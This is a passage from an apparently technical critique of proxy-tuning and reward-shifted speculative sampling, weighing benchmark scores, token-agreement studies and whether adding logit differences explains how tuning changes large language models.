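| Large model | Plain sampling | Best-of-n | Standard speculative sampling | Reward-shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.63 | 6.37 | 5.74 | 6.14 |
| OPT-6.7B | 3.21 | 3.28 | 2.00 | 3.88 |
| OPT-13B | 3.13 | 3.49 | 3.85 | 4.06 |

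The reward-shifted method scored highest on both OPT models. On Llama, it took 10.7 seconds per response, compared with 58 for best-of-n. Standard speculative sampling should leave the large model's distribution unchanged, so its scores should match those of plain sampling, but on the OPT models they differ by 1.21 and 0.72 points. Those differences are about as large as the reward-shifted method's gains. Each score comes from a single run, so these gains may not be real.

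It is also unclear whether the small draft models had learned the preferences they were supposed to transfer. Li, Wu and colleagues found that the implicit rewards of their three draft models were higher for the response that people preferred in 43%, 54% and 62% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The draft model for Llama-3-8B had the lowest figure, but Llama-3-8B's score still rose by half a point.

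### From reproducing a behaviour to explaining it

If adding a logit difference makes a large model behave like a tuned one, the difference was enough to produce that behaviour in the contexts tested. Tuning the large model directly might still have produced it in a different way. For example, a small model might learn to refuse requests that contain certain words, while a large one learns to recognise harmful intentions. Both would score well on a test with openly hateful prompts, but only the large model would refuse a harmful request in innocent words. A large base model with the small model's difference added could pass the same test, but like the small model, it would fail to refuse the innocently worded request.

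The formula also assumes the separation that it seems to reveal. Its terms can be regrouped as

z₁(t) + ( z_L(t) − z₀(t) )

which adds the benefit of larger pretraining to a small tuned model. In either form, the effects of pretraining and tuning simply add up. Real tuning can make the two interact, for instance by teaching a large model to use knowledge that the small one lacks. The 20-point gap on GSM between the proxy-tuned 70B model and the 70B chat model might come from such an interaction. It might also come from token-level error, or from differences in how well the two sizes were tuned.

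Ouyang and colleagues compared the models' choices more directly, by checking whether the base model would have chosen the same token at each point in 50 solutions written by the 32B model after reinforcement learning. The two models agreed on 95.2% of tokens. Adding the logit difference from a smaller pair raised agreement to 96.4%, which removed only about a quarter of the disagreements. Yet on the same benchmark, such differences recovered 40% of the accuracy gain with a 1.5B pair, 82% with a 7B pair and 95% with a 14B pair. The mixture seems to reach correct answers partly by different routes from the trained model.

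Ouyang and colleagues also interpret the 95% agreement as a sign that reinforcement learning mostly activates abilities the base model already has. The test does not justify that conclusion. At each token, the base model is given everything the trained model has written, including any key step the base model would not have produced itself. At 95% agreement, the models still disagree on 25 tokens in a 500-token solution, and a single one can determine whether the solution succeeds. Much mathematical writing is also easy to predict, so even unrelated models might agree on most of it.

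Comparing the small pair's logit difference with the large pair's in the same contexts gives better evidence of shared learning. Ouyang and colleagues did this for several pairs of Qwen models and found that the transfer recovered more accuracy when the two differences pointed in more similar directions. This supports the idea that training changes models of different sizes in similar ways, at least for one family, one training recipe and one kind of problem. However, the comparison requires a tuned version of the large model, which the method was meant to make unnecessary.
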